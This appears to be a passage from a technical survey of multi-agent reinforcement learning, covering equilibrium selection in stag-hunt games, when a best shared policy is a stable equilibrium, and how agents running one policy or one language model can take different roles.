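Wang and colleagues kept the agents selfish but let each give part of its reward to the other. In a single round, the giver only loses reward, so gifting creates no new pure-strategy equilibria. Agents will probably stop giving by the end of training, but early gifts can still change which equilibrium they reach.

Pairs of Q-learning networks trained 1,024 times for each setting. The payoff was 2 for hunting stag together and 1 for hunting hare, and the payoff for hunting stag alone varied.

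| Payoff for hunting alone | Runs reaching stag, no gifts | Runs reaching stag, with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts may work mainly by disrupting early learning, rather than by reducing the risk of hunting stag, which is Wang and colleagues' explanation. Avoiding the loss from giving matters more at first than choosing between stag and hare, so agents that happen to start out hunting stag may keep doing so for longer. In a single round, the partner's gift does not depend on the recipient's choice, so it adds the same amount to the payoffs for stag and hare and can't make stag relatively safer. The success rate with gifts was also close to 20% at every level of risk, and agents still ended up hunting hare in most runs.

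### How the learning rule changes the outcome

Two learning rules can settle on different equilibria even if every player learns only from its own reward. In log-linear learning, a well-studied rule, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders its action. That player picks each action with probability proportional to $\epsilon^{-r}$, where r is the action's reward given the other player's current action. As ε approaches 0, the player almost always picks the better action, and mistakes that lose a lot of reward become much rarer than mistakes that lose a little.

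In the stag hunt above, a mistake lowers a player's payoff by 1 at the stag equilibrium and by 11 at the hare equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, a player who reconsiders leaves stag about 9% of the time but leaves hare only about once in 100 billion times. The pair therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare. This result depends only on how much a player loses by leaving each equilibrium, not on the benefit of hunting together.

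In a learning rule by Jason Marden and colleagues, each player is either content or discontent, depending partly on its reward, which is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A content player nearly always repeats its last action, while a discontent player chooses at random. After any change in the players' actions, each player becomes content with probability $\epsilon^{1-r}$, where $r$ is its scaled reward. In the scaled stag hunt, each player earns 1 if both hunt stag and 0.79 if both hunt hare. With ε = 0.01, a player who has just reached the stag outcome always becomes content, but one who has just reached the hare outcome does so only 37% of the time. As ε approaches 0, the players spend almost all their time at the outcome with the highest total reward.

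In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) extend both rules to games with several states. Their algorithm learns the long-run value of every combination of actions in each state, then applies the chosen rule to these values as if they were the payoffs of a matrix game. They tested it on a two-stage stag hunt in which both players must choose stag twice to earn 3.75 each. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards hare, and Marden and colleagues' rule moved towards stag.

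The rule by Marden and colleagues favours the outcome with the highest total reward, even if it is not an equilibrium, so in the prisoner's dilemma it would favour mutual cooperation. But the guarantees apply only in the long run, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how long learning takes. Their algorithm also requires every agent to see the others' actions and store a value for every combination of actions, which becomes impractical with many agents.

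### When agents learn to avoid risk

Some researchers want agents to choose the safe equilibrium, in case a partner makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues, 2022) defines an equilibrium in which each player maximises its expected payoff minus γ times the variance caused by the other player's choices, where γ measures risk aversion, not discounting. Suppose the partner in the game above hunts stag 99% of the time. Stag then earns 0.88 more than hare on average, but its variance is 1.90 higher, so a player with γ above about 0.46 prefers hare. Slumbers and colleagues report that their method reached the safe outcome in a grid-world stag hunt and the baselines did not.

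*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents give up for this safety. Each agent plans for a partner whose behavior is somewhat worse for it than the partner's actual policy. A setting controls how pessimistic the agent is, and the agent also keeps some randomness in its choices. The researchers trained pairs of agents on a 9-by-9 grid, where the agents collected resources and then met to play a stag hunt. Hunting stag together earned each agent 4, hunting hare always earned 2, and hunting stag alone earned nothing.

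The least risk-averse pairs learned stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse pairs learned hare and earned about 20. In a single round with these payoffs, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because an agent that deviates alone from either one loses 2, although Gonzales and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant outcome. The agents' pessimism, or the difficulty of coordinating on the grid, must have led the most risk-averse pairs to hare.

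The researchers then made the partner take a fixed action some of the time, regardless of its policy. The risk-averse agents kept most of their original return at every noise level, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. However, these returns are measured relative to what each pair earned without noise, and the stag hunters started with three times as much. A stag pair that kept only 40% of its return would still earn about 24, more than the hare pair earned without noise.

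## Is the best shared policy stable when all agents have the same goal?

When all agents always receive the same payoff, no agent can improve on the best shared policy by changing its own policy alone. This also holds for a policy that is only better than similar shared policies, which is all that a gradient method can be expected to find. Several agents may still do better by changing together, and they nearly always can if the shared policy randomises.

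### Why no single agent can improve

Marschak and Radner (1972) pointed out that the best combination of policies in a common-payoff game must be a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could raise its own payoff by changing its policy, the change would raise everyone's payoff, so the original combination would not have been the best. In *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, McLennan (1998) used simple properties of such games to show that if honest voting leads a group with shared preferences to good decisions, strategic voting has an equilibrium that also leads to good decisions.

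Learning algorithms can rarely search every combination, so Emmons and colleagues consider shared policies that are only local symmetric optima, meaning that the payoff does not rise when all agents shift slightly to the same nearby policy. Their first theorem is that every local symmetric optimum in a symmetric common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, however large the change.

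The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose n agents share a policy, and one of them could raise the common payoff by d if it switched to action a.
2. Let every agent play a with a small probability p and follow the old policy otherwise.
3. The chance that exactly one agent switches is about np. The payoff then rises by d on average, and by symmetry it doesn't matter which agent switched.
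4. The chance that two or more switch is about n(n − 1)p²/2. The payoff may then fall a lot.
5. As p shrinks, the chance in step 4 shrinks much faster than the chance in step 3. For a small enough p, the joint change raises the payoff, so the old policy was not a local optimum.

Suppose ten agents share a policy. If exactly one agent switches to a different action, the team's reward rises by 1, but if two or more switch, it falls by 100. When each agent switches independently with probability 1%, the expected gain from lone switches is 0.09 and the expected loss from simultaneous switches is 0.43, so the change lowers the expected reward. When the probability is 0.1%, the gain is 0.0099 and the loss is 0.0045, so the change raises the expected reward.

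The third step fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lone defection raises the defector's payoff but lowers the other player's.

For two players with the same payoff, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* proves that the best shared policy is an equilibrium at every value of the similarity weight b, from 0 (only one player changes policy) to 1 (both do). The players can therefore disagree about how alike they are, and neither has a reason to abandon that policy.

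The first theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met. If each agent's payoffs differ from the common payoff by at most ε, no agent can gain more than 2ε by changing its policy alone. But the theorem does not guarantee a good policy. In the stag hunt with summed rewards, for example, always hunting hare is a local symmetric optimum.

### Two taxis and a coin toss

Emmons and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two self-driving taxis on the same team. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group.

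If one taxi serves the work group with probability p and the other with probability q, the expected payoff is

$$u(p, q) = 1 + p + q - 2pq.$$

When both taxis use the same probability p, this becomes 1 + 2p − 2p², which is highest at p = 0.5. The best shared policy is therefore to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other has an even chance of matching it whatever it does, so neither taxi can improve the payoff alone, although the two can improve it by changing together.

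| Change from the coin toss | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| One taxi serves the work group 60% of the time | 1.50 |
| Both serve the work group 60% of the time | 1.48 |
| One serves the work group 60% of the time, the other 40% | 1.52 |
| One always serves the work group, the other always the home group | 2.00 |

The coin toss is the best policy if both taxis must use the same one, but they do better if their probabilities shift even slightly in opposite directions. Shared-policy training never makes such a change unless the taxis have some way to act differently, such as an agent ID in their observations.

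In another version, both groups are so large that each needs two taxis. The team earns 1 if the taxis go to the same place and nothing otherwise. Tossing a coin is again a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi does it, the chance of a match is one half whatever the other does. But it is now the worst shared policy, earning 0.5 on average, while always going home or always going to work earns 1. This shows that a symmetric Nash equilibrium need not be a local symmetric optimum, even though every local symmetric optimum is a Nash equilibrium.

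The theorem also covers games in which only some agents share a policy, provided those agents are interchangeable in the game. In one example, a robot butler stands at each corner of a square and holds either food or drink. The guests at each corner can reach three of the four robots. Each group of guests gets 2 if it can fetch both food and drink, 1 if only drink, and 0 if only food. If all four robots share a policy, the best policy is for each to hold drink about 59% of the time, which gives each group 1.66 on average. If only opposite robots share a policy, one pair can hold food and the other drink, which gives every group 2. In both arrangements, no robot can improve the result by changing its policy alone.

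### When the simple choice is best

Agents that share a policy do not always benefit from trying to act differently from one another. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose a, b or c. If all choose a, the team earns 1. If exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, the team earns slightly more, 1 + ε. Every other combination earns nothing.

Robots with a shared policy must randomise to have any chance of the higher payoff. Their best chance comes from choosing b 10% of the time and c 90% of the time, which produces exactly one b in about 39% of rounds. The expected payoff is then about 0.39(1 + ε), so always choosing a is the best shared policy unless ε exceeds about 1.58.

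Always choosing *a* also withstands small joint changes, even if the robots change in different ways. A robot that occasionally chooses something else usually does so alone, and the team then earns nothing. The higher payoff requires all ten to choose something else in the same round, which is extremely unlikely if each robot rarely does so.

### Which optima survive joint changes?

Emmons and colleagues' second theorem shows that, in a non-degenerate common-payoff game, a local symmetric optimum remains a local optimum when several agents make small, possibly different changes if and only if it is deterministic. Small changes by several taxis can therefore improve on their coin toss, but small changes by the robots cannot improve on choosing a.

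If the policy is deterministic, a change by any single agent, with at most one exception, lowers the shared payoff. Changes by two agents might help when they coincide, but if the changes are small, they coincide much less often than one occurs alone.

If the policy randomises, each agent is indifferent between the actions it uses, so one agent switching between them alone does not lower the payoff. Some group of agents must be able to affect the payoff through its combination of actions, or the randomising would make no difference. The equilibrium payoff is an average over these combinations, so at least one of them must give a higher payoff than the average. The group can gain by shifting a little probability towards that combination, as the taxis do when one favours work and the other favours home.

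The non-degeneracy condition excludes two kinds of equilibrium. A deterministic equilibrium is degenerate if at least two agents could each switch to another action without changing the payoff. A randomised equilibrium is degenerate if no agent's choice among the actions it plays with positive probability affects the payoff. The following game shows why the theorem needs the condition.

| Common payoff | a | b | c |
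|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | −10 | 1 + ε |
| **c** | 1 | 1 + ε | −10 |

For small ε, the best shared policy is to choose a. But if one player chooses b with a small probability δ and the other chooses c with the same probability, the expected payoff rises by εδ². Neither player lowers the payoff by changing alone, so the players gain overall even though b and c rarely occur together.

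### How often is the best shared policy unstable?

To see how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated symmetric common-payoff games with 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions, 100 for each combination. In the random games, every payoff was an independent draw between −100 and 100. In the coordination games, payoffs were positive if all players chose the same action and negative otherwise.

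For each game, the researchers searched for the best shared policy 20 times from random starting points. Ten runs used a standard local optimiser, and ten used replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which actions that earn more than average become more common. The researchers kept the best policy found and checked whether it randomised. The shares of random games with an unstable optimum were as follows.

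| Players | 2 actions | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 38% | 49% | 59% | 60% |
| 4 | 42% | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| 5 | 45% | 48% | 49% | 47% |

In the smallest case, with two players and two actions, the best shared policy randomises exactly when the players get more reward from choosing different actions than from matching on either one. This happens in a third of random games, close to the 36% in the experiment.

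None of the coordination games had an unstable optimum, because their best outcome always has everyone choosing the same action. The figures for random games therefore don't predict how often real tasks will have unstable optima, which depends on whether the tasks reward agents for doing the same thing or for dividing the work.

A single search found the best shared policy about 93% of the time in the smallest random games but only 24% of the time in some of the larger coordination games. At least one of ten searches succeeded in 87% or more of the games in every setting, so restarting from different policies helps.

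Instability can greatly reduce the common payoff if several agents react at once. The researchers took the unstable random games, changed the agents' payoffs by a vanishingly small amount in the most harmful way, and then let every agent switch to its best response at the same time. The common payoff fell by an average of 56% to 90%, depending on the size of the game. In the taxi game, a tiny private bonus for going home would make both taxis go home, and the payoff would fall from 1.5 to 1.

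### Retraining one agent at a time

After training a shared policy, a designer might try to improve the team by training one agent's copy further while the others stay fixed. Emmons and colleagues point out that this cannot raise the payoff if the shared policy is a local symmetric optimum; at least two agents have to change. So if retraining one agent does help, shared training had not reached such an optimum.

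Retraining agents one at a time may still work if a change by one agent alone doesn't lower the payoff. Suppose one taxi drifts from the coin toss to serving the work group 51% of the time. The payoff stays at 1.5, but the other taxi can now raise it to 1.51 by always going home, and the first can then raise it to 2 by always going to work. A program that accepts only improvements would reject the initial drift. With the ten robots, retraining one at a time fails altogether, because any robot that departs from *a* alone reduces the payoff to zero.

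### The driver who cannot remember

A similar result holds for a single person with a poor memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who needs the second exit from a motorway. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for the second, and 1 for driving past both. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one, so he must follow the same rule at both. In effect, he is two agents with one policy and one payoff. John Isbell had proposed this reading in 1957, treating the decision maker as an organisation of many agents with the same interests.

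If the driver exits with probability x at each exit, his expected payoff is 1 + 2x − 3x². The best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, which earns 4/3 on average. Over many trips with this plan, three-fifths of his visits to an exit are to the first one, so when he reaches an exit, he believes it is the first with probability 3/5. If he keeps that belief fixed and chooses a new rule for the rest of the trip, he prefers to exit with probability 2/3, even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

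The conflict disappears if he decides only his present move and expects to follow the plan at the other exit:

- Leaving now earns 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Staying on the road earns 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test, which is also the test for a Nash equilibrium among agents that share a policy. They are undecided about whether it resolves the paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox, because the driver controls only his present move and should take his other moves as fixed.

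According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the plans that pass a test of this kind are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the driver's maximisation problem. At such a point, no small permitted change brings a first-order gain. These points include some minima, so a plan can pass without being optimal. Similarly, the coin toss can be both an equilibrium and the worst shared policy for the taxis.

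*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the link between forgetful agents and copies to prove that finding a symmetric equilibrium of a common-payoff game is computationally as hard as the general problem that gradient descent solves. The paper concludes that gradient methods are the best general approach. Without the symmetry requirement, the task is much easier because a program can look up the largest entry in the payoff table. For large teams, though, the table is too big to write down.

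### Several teams

The first theorem extends to competing teams, such as rival taxi companies where every car in a company receives that company's payoff. If no company can gain by slightly changing its shared policy while the others keep theirs, each company is at a local symmetric optimum of its own common-payoff game, so no individual taxi can gain by changing its policy alone. Training might never reach that state, because the companies' policies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

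Lee and Hung (2026) prove in *DelAC* that games of this kind always have a Nash equilibrium in which all members of a team use the same policy. Their algorithm trains one policy network per team. It estimates the value of each combination of actions and uses these estimates as the payoffs of a matrix game. It then solves for such an equilibrium and trains each team's network to imitate it. With two teams of ten agents and five actions each, the equilibrium calculation needs 22 variables instead of 220.

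Lee and Hung report that their method outperformed many existing algorithms in simulations. However, any equilibrium in which teammates act alike satisfies their equations, even one in which a team uses its worst shared policy. Training each team's policy by gradient ascent on the team's payoff would tend to move away from such an equilibrium.

### Limits for neural networks

Emmons and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that can assign any probability to any action. In a game with many steps, each "action" is a complete plan for the episode, which the agent chooses at the start. A neural network usually randomises separately at each step, which can make a local optimum much weaker.

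For example, a single robot might earn 1 for staying where it is, 5 for taking two steps in a row and 0 for stopping after one step. If it starts out always staying and then tries each step with a small probability p, its expected payoff is 1 − p + 5p², which is below 1 for every p between 0 and 20%. Gradient training therefore keeps it staying, although it could earn 5 by changing its policy alone. If it could instead put a small probability on the whole two-step plan, its expected payoff would rise. The theorem rules out gains from one agent changing alone only for policies that are locally optimal when probability can be shifted to whole plans in this way.

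The theorem is also harder to apply to continuous actions, because its proof moves a tiny amount of probability onto one action and leaves the rest of the policy alone. A network that steers a car often outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, so it can't add a small chance of a sharp left turn without changing the probabilities of all the other angles. Even where the theorem applies, designers may not be able to check how close a trained network is to a local optimum.

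## How can agents running one policy take different roles?

Agents that run one policy can take different roles only if something distinguishes them. Their observations often differ already, which is enough. Otherwise, a designer can label each agent, let the agents draw and compare random numbers, have them act one after another, or give each a few weights of its own. Labels are the easiest option and usually work well. But they let one policy contain any set of behaviours, so sharing a policy no longer restricts what each agent does.

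### The cost of acting alike

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which sharing a policy earns a team almost none of the possible reward. Each of n agents chooses 0 or 1, where n is even. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the reverse, and earns nothing otherwise. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time.

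Suppose instead that all agents choose 1 with the same probability p. Each of the two winning patterns has n/2 ones and n/2 zeros, so the expected reward is

$$J(p) = 2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2} = 2\,[p(1-p)]^{n/2}.$$

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The best shared policy is therefore to toss a coin, which earns 2/2ⁿ, or about 0.002 for ten agents.

The loss is this large because the reward requires particular agents to take particular roles. If any even split earned the reward, the coin toss would succeed with probability $\binom{n}{n/2}/2^n$, which is about 0.246 for ten agents.

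| Agents | Reward for one particular split or its reverse | Reward for any even split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.080 |

The loss is even smaller if a nearly even split also counts as success. When 100 agents each choose between two roles by tossing a fair coin, each role gets between 40 and 60 agents about 96% of the time.

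Sharing a policy can also greatly reduce a team's reward when every agent needs a different role, even if it doesn't matter which agent takes which. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) defines a permutation game in which n agents each choose one of n actions and earn a reward of 1 only if all their actions differ. The best shared policy picks an action uniformly at random and succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three agents, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten.

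### The XOR game

With two agents, both games reduce to the XOR game, where the team earns 1 if the agents choose differently and 0 if they match. This is the taxi game from the previous section with 1 subtracted from every payoff. Fu and colleagues prove that a shared policy can't earn more than 0.5 on average, and that two separate policies trained by policy gradient can reach 1. The shared policy is limited because both agents pick the first action with the same probability p, so they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5.

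Separate policies do better than a coin toss because training amplifies small differences between them. If one agent chooses 1 with probability 0.5 + x and the other with probability 0.5 + y, the expected reward is 0.5 − 2xy. Following the gradient changes x at a rate of −2y and y at a rate of −2x, so the sum x + y shrinks while the difference x − y grows. Eventually one agent always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0. Two policies that started exactly equal would stay equal if training had no noise, but random starting weights normally make them differ.

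Separate value estimates can still misrepresent the payoffs. Some popular Q-learning methods for teams, such as QMIX, combine the agents' estimates so that the top-rated joint action always consists of each agent's top-rated action. Fu and colleagues prove that no estimates of this kind can represent the XOR payoffs. If the first agent prefers action 1, every joint action in which it takes action 2 must be rated below the top-rated one, even though one of them is just as good. The theorem does not prove that such a method will fail, since the method could still settle on one of the two solutions by ranking that one first.

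### Why identical agents stay identical

In the XOR game, agents that choose their actions by coin toss earn half the reward on average, while agents that share a deterministic policy earn nothing. Two agents that run the same deterministic policy, start with the same memory and observe the same thing will take the same action. If the environment treats them alike, their next observations will also match, so they will keep acting identically until the game ends. More training can't solve this, because it is true of every deterministic policy.

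*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces the result to Angluin (1980), who proved that identical, anonymous processors cannot break their symmetry deterministically. In the paper's tests, six existing algorithms won the two-player XOR game half the time when the agents sampled their actions. They never won when each agent took its most probable action, as many systems do after training.

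In most environments, agents see different things and can take different roles without help. Patil and colleagues also tested their symmetry-breaking method in a foraging game where food kept reappearing at random places. The method made little difference because the agents' different surroundings already distinguished them.

### Labelling the agents

The simplest remedy is agent indication, which adds a label to each agent's observation, often a string of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's own position. Terry and colleagues prove that this removes every restriction that sharing places on the set of policies. If agent i's own policy is $\pi_i$, define a single policy by

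$$\pi\big((o, i), a\big) = \pi_i(o, a).$$

This policy takes the label i and observation o as input and acts as $\pi_i$ would on o. One policy can therefore represent any collection of policies, including the best collection for a team. Agents with different numbers of actions can also share the network if the designer pads the shorter action lists with unused entries.

Terry and colleagues prove only that a suitable shared policy exists, although they present the result as a proof that training converges to optimal policies. A real network also has to represent all the behaviours in the same weights, and an update that helps one agent can disrupt another's behaviour.

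Fu and colleagues tested labels in a game called Bridge, a longer version of XOR. Two agents start at opposite ends of a one-square-wide bridge, and each has to reach the other's end. One must step aside and wait. At every step, each agent receives a penalty that grows with its distance from its goal. A shared network without labels scored −0.64. A shared network with labels and a pair of separate networks both scored −0.48, the best possible score.

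Labels also helped in StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent. The figures below are median win rates over six training runs on some of the ten maps.

| Battle | One network, labelled | One network, unlabelled | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1% | 35.3% | 44.4% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
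| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against the same | 96.9% | 95.2% | 80.4% |
| MMM2 (mixed infantry) | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |

On the five maps where all of a team's units were the same type, labels raised the win rate by between 3 and 54 percentage points. On four of the five maps with mixed teams, they changed it by less than 3 points. Units of different types are already distinguishable without labels, which may explain the pattern, although unlabelled networks also had little room to improve on those four maps. On the fifth mixed-team map, labels doubled the win rate, but the results varied widely between runs.

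Separate networks did poorly in the larger battles because each had to learn from only one agent's experience. They did better in six short football drills with few players, where they beat the labelled network in three, roughly matched it in two and lost in the corner-kick drill. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the network agent-specific information, and trying separate networks if the team is small.

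The way a label is added to an agent's observation can greatly affect performance. Terry and colleagues compared several ways of marking an agent's type when the observation is an image. In Prospector, a game in which prospectors and bankers collect gold, the three best training configurations added a solid black or white layer to the image and scored between 29 and 40. The next best added an inverted copy of the image and scored 12. The configurations also differed in learning rate and other settings, so the labeling method may not explain the whole gap. In a maze game with two identical agents, six of the ten best configurations used no label.

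Labels also make it hard to add agents, because a network trained with four labels has no meaningful input for a fifth agent. And someone has to assign the labels.

### Drawing random numbers

Agents without labels can use random numbers to take different roles when they need to. Case and colleagues (2005), whose work Patil and colleagues build on, showed that identical agents can coordinate if they tell each other their random numbers. All agents can then follow the same rule, such as "the agent with the highest number takes the first role, and the agent with the next highest takes the second". Private random numbers are not enough, because no agent knows what the others drew.

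The agents must draw their random numbers separately. A shared random seed, which let the Kant-Q agents explore together, would give both agents the same number and leave them identical.

The method fails only if two agents draw the same number. With ten agents, the chance of a tie is about 4% if each draws 10 random bits and 0.004% if each draws 20. Patil and colleagues prove that the chance of winning the permutation game equals the chance that all the draws differ. However, their proof counts every tie as a loss, even though tied agents could still win by tossing coins. Two agents that each share one bit and toss coins after a tie would win the XOR game 75% of the time, rather than the 50% their result gives.

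If two agents play repeatedly and see each other's actions, they can take different roles without sending messages. Both can follow the same rule of choosing an action by coin toss each round until their actions differ, then keeping the action they last chose. The probability that their actions have differed by round t is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, and on average it takes two rounds.

Patil and colleagues built the announcement of random numbers into a neural network, a method they call Diamond Attention. At each step:

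1. Every agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and announces it to the team.
2. Each agent's network ignores information about teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number ignores all its teammates, and the one with the lowest considers everyone.
3. Every agent still sees all the tasks, such as the places to visit or the enemies to fight.

All agents use the same weights, but each receives a different selection of information, so they can act differently. The method won the XOR game every time with two or three players. It learned nothing useful with five players, who almost never found a winning combination by chance. When it was trained on two players with three actions and a third player was then added, it never won, while random choice would have won 22% of the time.

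The ranking helped the network transfer to larger battles in a simplified version of StarCraft. After training with five units on each side, the network won 49.7% of battles with eight on each side, while the same network without the ranking and a version that used unstructured random noise won none. On the map used for training, however, the network with the ranking won 83% of battles, compared with 100% for the version without it.

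Patil and colleagues argue that their method tolerates communication delays, but the agents can't form a ranking until they have received one another's numbers. The agents also draw new numbers at every step, so two of them might swap roles halfway through a job. Drawing the numbers once at the start of an episode would avoid this.

### Acting one after another

Agents can also separate if each sees what the earlier ones have chosen. In the XOR game, the first agent tosses a coin and the second picks the other action. In general, the probability of a joint action becomes

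$$\pi(a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid a_1)\,\cdots\,\pi(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1}).$$

One network can compute all of these terms because it takes the previous choices as input. Unlike a set of independent policies, it can also represent every good arrangement at once. In the permutation game with four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. Fu and colleagues found that separate policies always settled on one of the 24, while agents acting in sequence learned to use all of them.

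They also observed tactics that no independent policies produced. Two marines facing a single enemy stood still and took turns firing. The enemy kept turning towards whichever marine had just shot at it, and died before it reached either of them. In a football drill, three players passed the ball between them before scoring, while players with independent policies shot from a distance. Fu and colleagues picked these examples from recordings, so the examples don't show how often such tactics appear.

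The main drawback is time. The last agent in a team of 100 has to wait for 99 others at every step, and Fu and colleagues report that training also converges more slowly. The agents must also agree on an order. Patil and colleagues point out that, for identical agents, deciding who goes first is the same problem again. A designer can fix the order in advance, but each agent's place in it then serves as a label.

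### Giving each agent a few weights of its own

A designer can share most of a network and let a small part differ between agents. Some methods sort the agents into groups that each share a network, while others switch off different connections or whole units for each agent. Prism, the method of Kim and colleagues, changes the strength of patterns within each layer. It writes agent i's weight matrix as

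$$W_i = \sum_j s_j\, m_{ij}\, u_j v_j^{\top}.$$

Each term $u_j v_j^{\top}$ is a pattern of weights that all agents share, and $s_j$ is its overall strength. The factor $m_{ij}$ sets how strongly agent i uses the pattern. Some patterns are common to all agents. For each of the others, an agent learns a threshold and drops the pattern if its relative strength is below it.

This takes much less memory than giving each agent a separate mask over all the weights. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs and a team of 100 agents, Prism needs about 157,000 numbers, compared with 6.6 million for full masks, according to Kim and colleagues' formulas.

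Kim and colleagues found that the value of separate weights depended on the task. In foraging and StarCraft, where agents mostly do the same thing, a fully shared network learned faster and performed better than separate networks. Separate networks did better on simulated robots in which different agents controlled different body parts. All the agents observed the whole robot, so an unlabelled shared network would send every part the same command. Prism was competitive with the best methods in both kinds of task. On a four-legged robot, it also beat a shared network with labels.

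An agent with its own mask is no longer anonymous, because the mask labels it through the weights instead of the input. The impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to it, despite Patil and colleagues' objection that such masks are deterministic once training ends.

Fully separate networks create a different problem, because updates that would each help alone can do harm together. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents choose numbers and the team earns their product. Their average choices are −0.25 and 0.25. The first agent can increase the expected reward by raising its number, because the second's average is positive, and the second can increase it by lowering its number, because the first's average is negative. If both move by 1, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents one at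 a time. After the first moves to 0.75, the second increases the expected reward by moving up instead, and at 1.25 the reward reaches 0.94.

### Do roles emerge by themselves?

The Bridge results are the clearest evidence that one set of weights can learn distinct roles from reward alone. The best possible score requires one agent to wait while the other crosses, and the labelled network reached it without anyone specifying which agent should wait.

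The evidence from Prism is weaker. On the four-legged robot, the agents' masks were similar early in training and grew steadily more different. But the training objective included a bonus for differences between masks, so they would tend to diverge even if the task did not require different roles. Removing the bonus did hurt performance on that robot, which suggests the differences were useful.

Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained labelled agents with one shared Q-network on grids of up to 32 by 32 squares. Each agent earned 1 for reaching a single goal and received a small penalty for every step. An episode succeeded only if all the agents reached the goal. Success was stable on small, sparsely populated grids. As grids became larger or more crowded, success first became intermittent during training and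 then almost disappeared. When Yamaguchi removed the labels, these three regimes disappeared and the success rate no longer depended on how crowded the grid was.

Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive the whole pattern, arguing that without labels, the other agents' learning no longer changes each agent's surroundings. But the shared network still changes during training, so every agent's teammates change, even if they all change in the same way. The experiment also counted arrivals and did not measure roles. The smallest team had two agents on an 8-by-8 grid, and "walk to the goal" seems a good rule for both. Labels clearly affected learning, but they may not have done so by giving the agents different roles.

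### Role prompts on one language model

Teams of language models often use labels written in words. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes agents that share all their parameters and differ only in their role prompts. The prompt is part of the agent's observation, so it is a form of agent indication. An ordinary label gets its meaning only from training, but a language model has already learned something about how a planner or a critic should behave. Agents in these teams also usually act in sequence, because each reads what the previous one wrote.

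Agents that share one model can perform nearly as well as agents with separate models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) compares one 3-billion-parameter model with four separate models of the same size on questions that require several searches. The work includes planning, searching, summarising, updating what the team knows and answering. Both set-ups started with an F1 score (overlap with the correct answer) of about 0.20. The shared model learned more slowly but reached 0.522, compared with 0.529 for the separate models. Each set-up was run only once, so the gap of 0.007 may well be noise.

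*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a different pattern over training for a team in which one agent searches and another writes the answer. Sharing one set of added weights worked slightly better early on, probably because each role benefited from the other's experience. Separate sets later overtook the shared set, and their lead kept growing. A short training run could therefore make sharing look better than it would in a longer one.

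Designers choose the roles in these systems and may choose them badly. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead derives roles from records of a team's behavior, using patterns that predict later success. It turns each pattern into a written instruction and can also assign it a share of the added weights. On two sets of multi-step questions, the derived roles raised the share of exactly correct answers by 15.0 and 13.5 percentage points over a single agent. They also beat hand-written, random and shuffled roles, so the gain did not come just from giving the agents different instructions.

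### What is left of universalization?

If a policy can depend on an agent's identity, requiring every agent to follow the same policy rules out no combination of behaviours. For example, both players of a prisoner's dilemma can follow the policy "agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates". Agent 1 gets a payoff of 5 and prefers this policy to any other common policy, while agent 2 most prefers the reverse. Because no policy is both players' favourite, the game no longer has a simple Kantian equilibrium.

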